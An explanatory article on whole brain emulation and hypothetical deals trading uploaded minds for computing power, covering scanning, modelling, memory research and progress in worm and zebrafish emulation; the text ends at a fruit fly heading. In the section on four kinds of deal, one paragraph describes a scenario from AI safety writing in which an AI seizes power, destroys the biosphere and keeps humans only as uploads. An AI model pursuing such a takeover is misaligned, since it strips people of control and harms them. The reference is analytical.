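# Uploading human minds and trading them for computing power

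## What mind uploading is and what a trade of minds for compute would involve

Mind uploading is a proposed technology for copying the working structure of a person's brain into software, so that a computer running the software would remember, reason and act as that person does. Researchers usually call it whole brain emulation. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, describes the procedure as scanning a particular brain in detail, building a software model from the scan, and running the model, which must be faithful enough to behave essentially as the original did. Nobody has emulated a human brain. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has mapped down to its individual connections is about one cubic millimetre, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

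In a trade of minds for compute, somebody gives up a mind, or the data needed to start one, as part of a deal that includes processing power, memory or a place to run. No such deal exists today. Some people pay to be frozen after death, as Rowlands describes in *The Brits Paying To Be Frozen After Death* (2026), but nobody can run a mind from frozen remains.

An upload might want such a deal because it would need somebody's machines for as long as it existed. The owner of the machines might want it because they would get a worker that can be copied. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) lists "copyable human capital" among the consequences of emulation, and guesses that a human-level emulation would begin to compete with human workers at a price of roughly a million dollars.

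### Where the idea comes from

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea of mind uploading to a 1929 book by J.D. Bernal, who imagined people replacing their brain cells with synthetic parts without any break in consciousness. Science fiction writers began using the idea in the 1950s. In 1989 Ralph Merkle wrote the first careful technical analysis, and predicted that a complete map of the human brain's cellular connections was "only a few decades away". Almost four decades later, researchers have mapped the connections in a cubic millimetre of brain tissue.

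The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized mind uploading. His *Dualism Through Reductionism* describes an operation on a patient who stays awake. A robot surgeon measures a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that models the clump, and wires the program in beside it. The patient presses a button to switch between the tissue and the program until satisfied that there is no difference. The surgeon then removes the clump and starts on the next one. By the end, the skull is empty and the mind is running on the computer, though the patient never lost a train of thought. Moravec thought that "a faithful copy is exactly as good as the original", so a single scan of the whole brain would do just as well.

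The 2008 roadmap, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before, turned this into an engineering problem. Its central hypothesis is that people could copy a brain without understanding how it produces intelligence, as long as they had a complete inventory of its parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. The workshop deliberately left out economics, ethics and personal identity, and Zanichelli and colleagues also leave aside consciousness and the preservation of personality. So the technical literature covers how to build an upload, but mostly leaves open whether it would be conscious or would still be the same person.

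### From a living brain to a running copy

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, or nerve cells. A neuron collects signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own down a fibre called an axon. It connects to other neurons at synapses, junctions with gaps of 20 to 30 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Synapses vary in how strongly they pass signals on, and experience changes their strengths. Most neuroscientists think these changes are a large part of how brains store memories. A connectome is a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. Sandberg and Bostrom count at least 10^14 (a hundred trillion) synaptic strengths in a human brain.

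Researchers currently have to destroy a brain to get its connectome. They fix the tissue chemically, take the brain out, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image the sections, usually with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from one section to the next, and people correct the software's mistakes. This is a destructive scan, and the biological person does not survive it.

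Sandberg and Bostrom looked for a non-destructive scanning method, which would leave the person alive. Their workshop's rough consensus was that emulation needs images with a resolution of about 5 nanometres in two directions and 50 in the third. They thought magnetic resonance imaging was the only non-invasive method that might work even in principle. But the natural drift of water molecules in living tissue stops it from resolving anything smaller than about 7.7 micrometres, which is over a thousand times too coarse. Brain tissue also moves, by 110 to 266 micrometres in cats from the arterial pulse alone. Moravec's clump-by-clump surgery would be harder still, since the surgeon would have to scan a living brain and splice into it at the same time. This analysis dates from 2008, but Zanichelli and colleagues still describe connectome mapping as inherently destructive. Anyone who traded away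 a scan of their own brain, made with something like present methods, would die from the scan.

The scan produces a scan file, the stored data from which an upload can start. Its size depends on what the owner keeps. Raw images of a human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, estimates the world's storage capacity in 2025 at tens to hundreds of zettabytes. A finished model would be far smaller, because Schons gives only 1 to 100 kilobytes for a digital neuron and its synapses. If human neurons fall in that range, 86 billion of them need between 86 terabytes and 8.6 petabytes. This would fit on a handful of large disks at the low end and perhaps a rack of them at the high end, which is small enough to copy, sell or steal.

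A scan file does nothing until someone runs it. Each running copy is an instance, and a host (whoever controls the computers) can start several instances from one file. One person would then have several continuers, which is called branching. Moravec called the stored version a tape. If an accident wrecked the machine you were running on, someone could use the tape to restart you in another, without whatever you had experienced since the recording.

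### Emulation and simulation

A program can act like a person without being an upload. Zanichelli and colleagues use Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but doesn't necessarily reproduce the internal causes of those outputs. An emulation produces the same outputs by implementing the system's internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail.

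Sandberg and Bostrom also give the distinction in symbols. Suppose a brain has state $x(t)$, receives input $I$ and produces output $O(t)$, with

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t)).$$

A model has its own state $X(t)$ and its own functions $F$ and $G$. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, $F = f$, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This added condition rules out a model that produces the right outputs only because someone picked a clever $G$. Brains are probably chaotic, so even an excellent copy would drift from the original over time. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

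The words "at a chosen level" would matter a good deal in a contract, because someone has to choose the level, which can range from whole neurons down to single molecules. A firm could pick a coarse level and still call its product an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum criteria for that label, but they treat the accuracy of models that meet them as a separate question.

They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory trace or report that there wasn't one. The model falls short because a diary contains far less information than it would take to determine the state of the writer's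 brain.

Recording more of a person's life would help only to a limited extent in reconstructing their brain. Sandberg and Bostrom consider recording everything a person sees and does over a lifetime, and put the total at under 2×10^14 bits. That is about two bits for each synaptic strength, with none left to specify which neurons connect to which, and most of those bits would presumably describe the person's surroundings. Turchin (2018), in *Digital Immortality*, is more optimistic and proposes "indirect mind uploading", in which a future superintelligent AI rebuilds a person from the traces they left behind. Such an AI could rule out a great many candidate brains. But however intelligent it was, it couldn't distinguish between two brains that would have left exactly the same traces, so it couldn't recover a memory that left no trace outside the brain. The proposal is more promising if a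 personality depends on much less than the full state of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does. Turchin also says the result counts as a form of immortality only if the problem of personal identity turns out to have a "copy-friendly" solution.

Several current projects with names that suggest uploading are simulations in this sense. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. One of the project's main instruments measures blood oxygen and flow. Each data point from that kind of scanner typically averages over tens of thousands of neurons, so the model won't capture anyone's individual synapses. "Mindclones", software avatars that are supposed to become conscious one day, are already "available in unconscious formats", according to *Six wild ideas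 for perpetuating your mind* (2026). Models built from real wiring are still at the scale of insects. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems showed a replica of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons that walks and grooms in a simulated body. It can't form memories, as Nexithon Technologies explains in *The Fly in the Machine* (2026).

### Four kinds of deal

In the simplest deal, a person gives a company a scan and receives compute to live on. Hosting costs the company money every year, so the scan has to be worth something to it. If the company may use the scan only to run the customer, the customer is buying hosting and must pay some other way. The scan works as payment only if the company can use it for something else, such as research or starting more copies.

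A person might instead license copies of their mind to work in exchange for the hosting of one copy that can live as it likes. The biological person would sign the agreement before the working copies exist.

Someone other than the scanned person can also sell the scan file, such as an heir, a liquidator winding up a failed storage company, or a thief. The buyer gives the seller compute or something else of value, while the scanned person gets nothing and may never find out. The seller can keep a copy and sell it again.

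Finally, an AI could offer uploading in return for physical resources. People would move onto its hardware and give up the land, energy and matter that their bodies and the Earth's environment now use. The closest thing in the literature is a passage in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* about an AI that has seized power and has only a tiny amount of motivation to keep humans alive. Such an AI might wreck the biosphere and still keep people in a shelter, or scan and upload them, "especially if they would consent". It would give up more by sparing the Earth than by keeping the people alive. This would be a trade only if the people had something to withhold. People now propose much more ordinary deals with AI systems. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes offering a model money, or compute for its favourite tasks, in exchange for doing something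 that humans can verify.

### An example contract

The following contract between a company and a dying person is invented. It serves as a fixed case for testing arguments.

1. The company scans the dying person's brain destructively.
2. The company runs one instance of the upload for 20 years.
3. The company may run 100 further instances for a year's work each and then erase them.
4. The company may change the software.

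Under the contract, the customer gives the company a scan of their mind and a licence to put copies of it to work, in exchange for hosting. The company provides 20 years of running time and can take up to 100 years of labour, which is up to five years of work for each year of hosting.

The customer has to fulfil their side of the trade first and can't undo it. After the scan, no biological person is left to complain if the file turns out to be unusable or the company goes bankrupt a few years later.

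The clauses also don't set a running speed, which could matter more than anything else in them. Schons describes a simplified model with as many neurons as a human brain, which took about ten hours on 14,012 graphics processors to simulate five minutes of brain activity. At that rate, 20 calendar years of hosting would give the customer two months of experience. Moravec imagined uploads running a thousand times faster than a brain. At that speed, a worker would experience a thousand years in one calendar year.

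Clause 3 is a problem even for Moravec, who is about as favorable to copying as anyone in this literature. Moravec holds that a person is a pattern, and that erasing a copy the instant after making it kills nobody because the pattern survives elsewhere. But copies that keep running have different experiences and become different people. In Moravec's example, two copies live apart for a year before someone kills one, and Moravec calls the killer "the murderer of a unique human being". Clause 3 would allow a hundred such killings. Moravec also speculates about merging the memories of separate copies, which might reduce the loss, but the contract provides only for erasure.

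"Software" in clause 4 is ambiguous, because an upload's memories and character are part of the same system as the program that runs them. A change to the software could fix a bug in the neuron model or make a worker more obedient. Moravec looked forward to uploads examining and improving their own programs, but here the company holds that power.

The two sides also need different things from the technology. Sandberg and Bostrom place an emulation that behaves like one particular brain near the top of their scale of success. Above it they place three achievements, and they are unsure how these relate: an emulation that can fill a social role such as a job, one that is conscious, and one that is a continuation of the original person. The company can make its money from the job alone. The dying customer presumably wants to wake up, which also requires consciousness and continuation. A company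 could even run a good simulation under clause 2 and hope that the family never noticed. The family could ask it about the customer's childhood, but they couldn't check an answer that only the customer had known.

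## What a faithful copy of a brain would have to capture

In the example contract, the company agrees to run an upload, but none of the four clauses specifies how much of the customer's brain the software must reproduce. Neuroscientists couldn't currently say how much is needed. Schons calls it "absolutely unclear" how accurate an emulation must be to preserve someone's identity. There is, however, a proposed minimum for calling a model an emulation.

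### The minimum criteria

Zanichelli and colleagues rate brain models on seven dimensions, each running from pure simulation to very fine biological detail. Their companion website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), lists requirements for a "minimal brain emulation" that cover five of the seven dimensions.

One criterion for a faithful copy is connectivity. A crude model connects neurons at random, and a better one follows statistical rules about which kinds of neuron tend to connect. A minimal emulation needs an accurate connectome, down to individual synapses. Of all the criteria, this one ties a model most closely to a particular person, because statistical rules would fit anyone's brain about equally well.

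The model must also include nearly all of the neurons. The full report, dated September 2025, counts a model as "whole brain" if it has at least 90% of them, while the website uses a stricter threshold of 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Even at 95%, a model of a human brain could lack 4.3 billion neurons. Those could include the entire hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events, because it makes up far less than 5% of the brain by either neuron count or volume.

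The model also needs different types of cells. The broadest division is between neurons that excite their targets and neurons that inhibit them, and researchers divide these much further. Each simulated neuron must be at least a point neuron, which has a single voltage for the whole cell and fires when that voltage gets high enough. More detailed models divide the cell into compartments with their own voltages, so that a branch can respond locally to its inputs. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes, though some models use thousands. The simulation must also track individual spikes, the electrical pulses of about a millisecond that neurons send to each other.

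Plasticity and neuromodulation are on the seven-part scale but not on the website's list of minimum requirements. Plasticity covers the changes experience makes to a brain, from synapses that weaken for a few seconds to connections that grow or disappear permanently. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as dopamine, that alter how whole populations of neurons respond. So a model with frozen synapses could apparently qualify as a minimal emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that the models they use to estimate hardware needs leave out long-term plasticity and couldn't form new memories. A customer who spent 20 years on such a model would remember life up to the scan and almost nothing after it. Schons's stricter working definition of a "biologically faithful" emulation requires full growth and pruning of connections, interacting neuromodulators, multi-compartment neurons, non-neural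 cells and a virtual body.

A model that meets every criterion on either list could still be a bad copy. The criteria mostly cover what goes into the model, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean how closely the model's predictions match measurements from the biological brain. If a company put every neuron and synapse in the right place but gave the neurons the wrong electrical properties, the simulated brain might be silent or have a permanent seizure.

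### From wiring to activity

It's easiest to see how this could happen in the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, about the simplest model that counts as a point neuron. It treats the cell's membrane as an electrical circuit that stores charge and slowly leaks it. The voltage $u_i$ of neuron $i$ follows

$$\tau_i \frac{du_i}{dt} = -(u_i - u_{\mathrm{rest},i}) + R_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j(t - d_{ij}).$$

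Here $s_j$ is the signal from the spikes of neuron $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the delay before it arrives, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the synapse, which is negative if the synapse is inhibitory. The resistance $R_i$ converts incoming current into voltage, and $\tau_i$ sets how quickly the voltage drifts back to its resting value. When the voltage $u_i$ reaches a threshold $\theta_i$, the neuron fires and $u_i$ drops to a reset value.

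A wiring map shows which of the $w_{ij}$ are zero. This is a lot of information because most pairs of neurons don't connect. The map also gives a rough idea of how strong the other connections are. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work by Holler and others, who recorded from synapses in slices of mouse cortex, imaged the same tissue, and found that a synapse's size reliably predicts its strength. The delays depend partly on the length and thickness of the axon, both of which are visible in the images.

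But electron microscopy captures very little about molecules. Whether $w_{ij}$ is positive or negative depends on the chemical the synapse releases and the receptors it binds to. The resting voltage, the threshold and (to a large extent) $R_i$ and $\tau_i$ depend on the cell's ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. An ordinary wiring map doesn't directly show any of these quantities.

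Small errors in them can matter a great deal. Suppose a neuron has $\tau_i$ = 20 milliseconds, and a steady input would lift its voltage 21 millivolts above rest if it never fired. If the neuron's threshold is 20 millivolts above rest and its voltage resets to rest after each spike, it fires every $20 \ln(21/(21-20)) \approx 61$ milliseconds, or about 16 times a second. With a threshold 2 millivolts lower, it fires about 26 times a second, and with one 2 millivolts higher, it never fires. The three versions could look identical in a connectome.

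Tuning the unknown values until the model behaves like a brain may not recover the brain's actual values, because many different settings can give the same behaviour. Prinz, Bucher and Marder reported in 2004 that different circuit parameters can produce similar activity, and there is now a large literature on this. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that a circuit has far more adjustable properties than its output has independent features, so many circuits must share each output.

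Much of this work concerns the pyloric circuit of crustaceans, a small group of neurons that fire in a repeating three-part rhythm. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of model circuits that all fired in the same order with similar timing, even though seven of their 15 parameters ranged over more than 94% of the values the researchers allowed. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* reports that changes to the synapses disrupted the rhythm less than changes to the neurons' own ion channels, which is unwelcome for anyone relying on a wiring map. But the pyloric circuit generates a rhythm rather than storing memories, and the balance could easily be different in the human cortex.

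The ambiguity also appears in a circuit more closely involved in memory. *Degeneracy Explains Diversity in Interneuronal Regulation of Pattern Separation* models the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus that helps keep similar memories apart. Four of its model networks had similar activity and separated patterns about equally well, but their synaptic strengths were very different, and some networks effectively lacked connections that others had. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, researchers trained ten models of visual cortex without requiring realistic synaptic strengths. These models matched recorded firing rates nearly as well as models that did have to meet that requirement (a similarity score of 0.70 against 0.73), but they learned different rules for which neurons excite which. A model can therefore reproduce a circuit's activity without reproducing the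 connections behind it, which by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition makes it a simulation.

A brain's wiring and recordings of its activity constrain a model much better together than either does alone. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studied this with pairs of artificial networks. A "teacher" network stands in for the real brain, and a "student" network with the same connections but different cell and synapse properties is trained to reproduce the teacher's activity. The connections alone often weren't enough to determine the teacher's activity, but when recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons were added, the student's activity came to agree with the teacher's.

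This is probably the most encouraging result for uploading in this part of the literature, but the case is idealized because the student has a perfect wiring map and is the same kind of network as the teacher. A real connectome has tracing errors, and a real neuron is more complicated than any model of it. Nobody knows how large a "small subset" would have to be in a human brain. Neuralink's N1, a current implant described by Zanichelli and colleagues, has 1,024 electrodes, or about one for every 84 million neurons in a human brain.

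Another way to fill in the missing values is to use what a circuit is for. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* starts from the wiring of the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. It sets the network's unknown parameters by training the network to detect motion, without using any recordings of the neurons, and the predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. This works because researchers know what the circuit does, and it does the same thing in every healthy fly. It's hard to see an equivalent for the parts of a brain that make someone a particular person. Researchers could turn "being this customer" into a training objective only by using records of the customer's behaviour, and the method would then be limited by what those records contain.

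### Where the brain keeps memories

How much these gaps matter to a customer depends on which physical features hold memories. There is good evidence that the physical traces of long-term memories, called engrams, are fairly static. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients still have their memories when they recover. Drugs that block protein production can disrupt a memory around the time of learning but have no effect on recall six or more days later. If so, a scan file wouldn't need to record what every neuron was doing at the moment of death.

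The leading view is that the engram, the physical trace of a memory, is in the synapses. A 2016 review by Mu-ming Poo and others, *What is memory?*, claimed a "clear consensus" that it resides in specific assemblies of synapses. In *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (2019), Abraham, Jones and Glanzman found that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence was still missing. Rival or additional candidates include lasting changes in a neuron's excitability, chemical modifications inside the cell, and changes in the insulation around axons.

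Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, checked the claimed consensus by surveying 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. They wrote to 305 people who had published on engrams or related topics and to 4,125 people listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. Among those with working addresses, 33 people in the first group (12.1%) and 279 in the second (7.3%) responded, and about three quarters of these finished. Engram researchers received $75 for a completed survey, and the others received $20. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited self-selection by people keen on uploading. Still, over 90% of those contacted didn't answer, and the paper's author affiliations include the European Biostasis Foundation, which works on preserving people after death.

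In the survey's best-known result, 70.5% of respondents agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strengths, "rather than in molecular or subcellular details". The question began with a statement that some neuroscientists hold this view, which may have swayed a few respondents. The word "primarily" also let them agree while still thinking that molecular details play some role. When asked which features someone would have to measure to read out a memory, a majority said that the types and locations of individual biomolecules would be necessary in at least some instances, and a standard connectome includes almost none of this information.

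Only 45.6% agreed that even one non-trivial memory could in principle be read from a static snapshot of a whole brain, including its biomolecules, while 32.1% disagreed. This figure may be lower than the 70.5% partly because finding where a brain stores information is easier than decoding it. Many respondents thought reading a memory would also require recordings of changing neural activity (46.5%) or background about the animal's experiences (43.0%). An emulation might avoid some of these difficulties, because nobody has to interpret a memory from outside if the emulated brain can recall it.

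In the survey's separate questions about emulation, respondents imagined having a detailed structural map of one animal's brain, of the kind an ideal preservation procedure might allow, plus many activity recordings from other members of its species. The median probability they gave that someone could in theory build an emulation that reproduced the original animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40%. The median rose to 62% when the scenario included recordings from the same animal.

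These medians are a poor guide to what a typical neuroscientist thinks. On the related question of whether a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, the median was 41%, but the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. Respondents also tended to assume their colleagues agreed with them. The median on this question was lower among the engram researchers than in the conference group, 30% against 50%, but there were so few engram researchers that the difference could be chance.

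The respondents also gave dates by which they were 50% confident that someone would have emulated at least one member of a species. The medians were 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for the mouse and 2125 for a human. For a human, the median dates for 10% and 90% confidence were 2075 and 2200. The human figures are coarse, because the survey offered only 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never" as options after 2095. They also predate the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, and AI already does much of the neuron tracing.

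### What could be generic

A faithful copy may need to include more than the neurons and synapses in current models. Electron microscopy often misses electrical synapses, which let current pass directly between cells. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, also influence neural activity. Brains use hundreds of neuromodulatory signals, including small proteins called neuropeptides, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them. A copy that left out any of these could lose part of what makes someone who they are.

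A faithful copy would also have to account for the body. Zanichelli and colleagues set out the argument that a person's motor skills fit the length and weight of their limbs, and that hormones and metabolism continually shape mood and drives. An upload in a standard virtual body might be clumsy or have a different temperament.

The usual reply is that an upload could use generic values for most of this. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* splits the problem into scanning, which reads out the specific state of one brain, and "functionalization", which is roughly learning how such a state produces activity. Researchers could learn this from other brains, or from animals, and reuse the results for every upload. On this view, neurons of the same type and shape behave much alike, and the scan supplies what is specific to the person. Zanichelli and colleagues report a similar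 argument by McKenzie about the body, that people can lose limbs and organs, or have the function of a cochlea or retina replaced, without losing their core memories or identity. McKenzie also distinguishes lasting memories and traits from passing states such as a hormonal mood.

The reply seems strong for limbs and organs, but an upload needs plasticity to adapt to a new body, and plasticity isn't on the list of minimum criteria. The reply is weaker for neurons. If a brain stores part of a memory by making certain neurons more excitable, that part is in the thresholds $\theta_i$, and replacing them with an average for the cell type would erase it.

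Averages can also fail for a purely mathematical reason. Suppose a toy circuit works only when a synaptic strength $w$ times an excitability $g$ equals 1. It works in one person with $w = 2$ and $g = 0.5$, and in another with $w = 0.5$ and $g = 2$. Their average excitability is 1.25. If a company combines that average with the first person's scanned $w$ of 2, the product is 2.5 and the circuit fails. Real neurons adjust their own properties to keep their activity within a normal range, and an emulation could include that process. This might well restore healthy activity, but not necessarily the same person's activity, because of the many-solutions problem.

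The survey roughly shows how neuroscientists weigh all this, since its 40% scenario allowed only generic recordings and its 62% scenario added the individual's own. Respondents apparently thought that live recordings would help a good deal but weren't strictly necessary. Experiments could provide better evidence than opinion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) proposes using animals with under a million neurons to settle which structures are essential before anyone scales up to mammals. Researchers could in principle collect nearly everything about such an animal's brain, build a very detailed model, and then remove one kind of detail at a time to see whether the model still works.

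### Testing whether a copy is of this person

Most existing tests check whether a model resembles a brain of the right species. Zador and others have proposed an "embodied Turing test", in which a virtual animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from a real animal's, so an artificial beaver would have to build dams. A model of a generic beaver would pass this test, but a customer needs one that can distinguish a copy of their own brain from a model of a generic human brain.

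One option is to predict brain activity that nobody used in building the model. ZAPBench, a benchmark based on recordings from a larval zebrafish, gives a model 10 seconds of activity and scores its predictions for the next 30 seconds across more than 70,000 neurons. To make this a test of individuality, write $E(M, P)$ for the error when model $M$ predicts the held-out activity of person $P$. A copy $M_A$ of Anna should satisfy

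$$E(M_A, A) < E(M_B, A)$$

for copies $M_B$ of other people, and it should also beat a model with average human wiring. Anna's brain won't respond identically to the same picture twice, so the best possible score is set by how much Anna differs from one occasion to the next.

Coarse recordings would make the test too easy. Lu and others' human-sized model, which ran on 14,012 graphics processors, took its wiring from brain scans divided into three-millimetre cubes, each of which would hold about two million neurons. Although the model didn't include any person's individual synapses, after it was tuned to one set of brain imaging data, its activity correlated with that data at 0.75 across the cortex and above 0.98 in the regions that received the input.

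A copy is less likely to pass a test by accident if the test involves perturbation, because circuits that behave the same when left alone can react differently to a jolt of current if their connections differ. In mice, researchers can perturb chosen neurons with optogenetics, which makes them respond to light. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* compared models fitted to ordinary recordings and found that some realistic features, such as spiking neurons and separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, improved predictions of the effects of perturbation. Nobody can currently use optogenetics this way in a living human brain. Doctors can stimulate people's brains with magnetic pulses or implanted electrodes, but these affect large groups of neurons at once, so the test would be much less precise.

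Private memories can be tested with less equipment. The survey gave the memory of a password as an example of a non-trivial memory, and a password would make a good test. Before the scan, the customer could memorize six words drawn at random from a list of 2,000 and leave a sealed copy with a notary. There are about 6×10^19 possible sequences, so an imitation trained on the customer's diaries and messages would have essentially no chance of guessing the right one. The customer could also answer a hundred questions about their life that nobody else could answer, then answer them again some months later to show how often they contradict themselves, and seal the answers. A good copy should agree with the sealed answers about as often as the customer did.

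A company that learned to decode memories directly from the scan could still cheat by extracting the six words and giving them to a simulation. Passing would show that the scan contained the memory, but not that the program answering the questions was an emulation. An independent examiner would therefore need access to the running model to check that changing the relevant synapses changes the answer. Recall of facts is also weak evidence that the copy has the customer's character, or that it would learn and change over the years as the customer would have.

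If the scan is destructive, someone has to collect all this comparison data while the customer is still alive. The example contract doesn't require this.

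## How far brain emulation has come, from the worm to the human

To emulate a brain, researchers need to record what its neurons do, map how they connect, and run a model built from both kinds of data. In their report, Zanichelli and colleagues find that all three have advanced substantially but unevenly since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. Researchers can now map essentially every neuron in a fly's nervous system, but by the report's count, nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. So even if someone built a perfect model of a whole brain, nobody could yet check the activity of every neuron in it against the animal it came from.

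### Recording, mapping and modelling

Calcium imaging covers the most neurons. Researchers modify an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires an electrical spike. They then film the glow through a microscope. They have followed about a million neurons at once this way in the mouse cortex. But the films typically have 1 to 30 frames per second and a spike lasts about a millisecond, so many spikes blur together. Electrodes detect individual spikes, but only from a few hundred to a few thousand neurons near the probe. A newer method, voltage imaging, uses a protein whose glow changes with the cell's voltage. It is approaching tens of thousands of neurons at useful speeds in larval zebrafish, though only for short periods.

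Zanichelli and colleagues compare recordings by multiplying the number of neurons $N$ by the number of samples per second $f$, which they cap at 200:

$$B = N \times \min(f, 200).$$

By this measure, recordings have improved roughly a hundredfold since 2008. The measure does not include how long a recording lasts, and the longest recordings in any species still cover less than a hundredth of the animal's life.

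Mapping has changed more. Electron microscopes are faster, and AI software does most of the tracing that people once did by hand. Most of the human labour in these projects goes into proofreading, which means correcting the software's mistakes.

For a small animal, running the model is the easy part, since a single graphics processor can simulate an insect's entire nervous system if the neurons are simple enough. Knowing what to put in the model is harder, because a wiring map leaves out many of the values that determine when a neuron fires. The model also needs a body before anyone can see it behave, and the choice of body matters a good deal.

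### The worm

*C. elegans* is a worm about a millimetre long, with about 300 neurons. White and others published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work in which they traced neurons through printed micrographs with coloured pens. They had to combine images from five animals (three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and an adult male), so the result wasn't a map of any one worm. Researchers have since made about ten maps of single worms, which show that even genetically identical worms differ in some synapses.

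Recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons. In one large set, researchers filmed about 150 neurons in the head of each of some 60 freely moving worms, for 16 minutes at 1.7 frames per second. Multiplying neurons by frames per second gives $B = 150 \times 1.7 = 255$, which is about 0.4% of the maximum for the whole animal, $300 \times 200 = 60{,}000$. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the recordings, because most of the worm's neurons are thought to use slow, graded signals rather than spikes.

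The worm is also the animal in which researchers have tested most directly how well wiring predicts activity. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment by Randi and others, who activated neurons with light and measured how the signal spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often didn't go where the wiring map predicted. Worm neurons also communicate by releasing molecules that travel outside the synapses, which a standard wiring map doesn't show. The worm's genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides that could play this role.

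OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, is the best-known attempt to model the whole animal. Its simulated worm can crawl, but the nervous system receives no feedback from the body about its movement. The project also had to borrow many electrical properties from other species because few people have measured them in worms. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm includes sensory feedback and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement. Simeon and others instead trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The best networks predicted activity for up to about 20 seconds, but they are simulations rather than emulations because nobody built the worm's mechanisms into them.

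Forty years after the first wiring map, nobody has faithfully emulated a 300-neuron animal. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute much of the delay to immature tools, so the lack of success doesn't prove that the task is impossible.

Researchers first used light to control worm neurons in 2005, and tracking individual neurons is still difficult because the worm's body constantly bends. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Still, the worm shows that researchers can have a wiring map for decades without being able to turn it into a working copy.

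### The larval zebrafish

A zebrafish larva is transparent, so a microscope can record activity across about 80% of its brain while the fish is alive. The head is usually held still, and the recording is usually too slow to distinguish individual spikes. Estimates of the neuron count vary with the fish's age and with what people include. Zanichelli and colleagues give about 100,000 on their website, while the newest project to map the brain's wiring counts about 140,000.

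Two wiring datasets now cover the whole brain, and each adds information earlier maps lacked. The first, Fish1, comes from a seven-day-old fish. Before imaging its brain with an electron microscope, researchers photographed it under a light microscope, using labels that marked some neurons as excitatory and others as inhibitory. Harvard University, which released the data with Google, counts 187,053 cell bodies in the brain, spinal cord and ganglia, of which 41,425 have one of these labels. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection*, the dataset's 2025 preprint, reports 30 million synapses and classifies most of them as excitatory, inhibitory or modulatory. An ordinary connectome doesn't distinguish excitatory from inhibitory connections, and these classifications help fill that gap, but proofreading continues and is open to volunteers from other laboratories.

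The second dataset combines wiring and activity from one animal. According to Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire*, the Janelia Research Campus, Harvard and Google filmed the brain of a six-day-old fish while the fish was behaving, then sectioned and imaged the same brain. *Connectivity and dynamics across an entire vertebrate brain* (Chen, 2026) reports that during filming the fish followed moving scenery, swam towards light, reacted to flashes, adjusted its effort, and gave up when swimming didn't move it forward. Researchers can look up both the activity and the connections of more than half of the fish's neurons.

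A serious test of emulation needs this kind of data. In Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's experiments with artificial networks, the wiring plus recordings from a few neurons were enough to predict the activity of the rest. Researchers can now try this with a real vertebrate brain by tuning a model to some of the fish's neurons and checking its predictions for the others. Results may take a while, because the map needs about 35 person-years of proofreading and outside laboratories with early access have agreed not to submit papers before December 2027.

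Existing zebrafish models cover single circuits or behaviours. One uses wiring to predict activity in the circuit that holds the eyes in position, and another has a simulated body that follows moving scenery. Such models have mostly left out learning, but a recent study led by Columbia University combined the wiring of part of an elephantnose fish's hindbrain with other data to model how the circuit learns to predict sensations. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far.

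### The fruit fly's wiring

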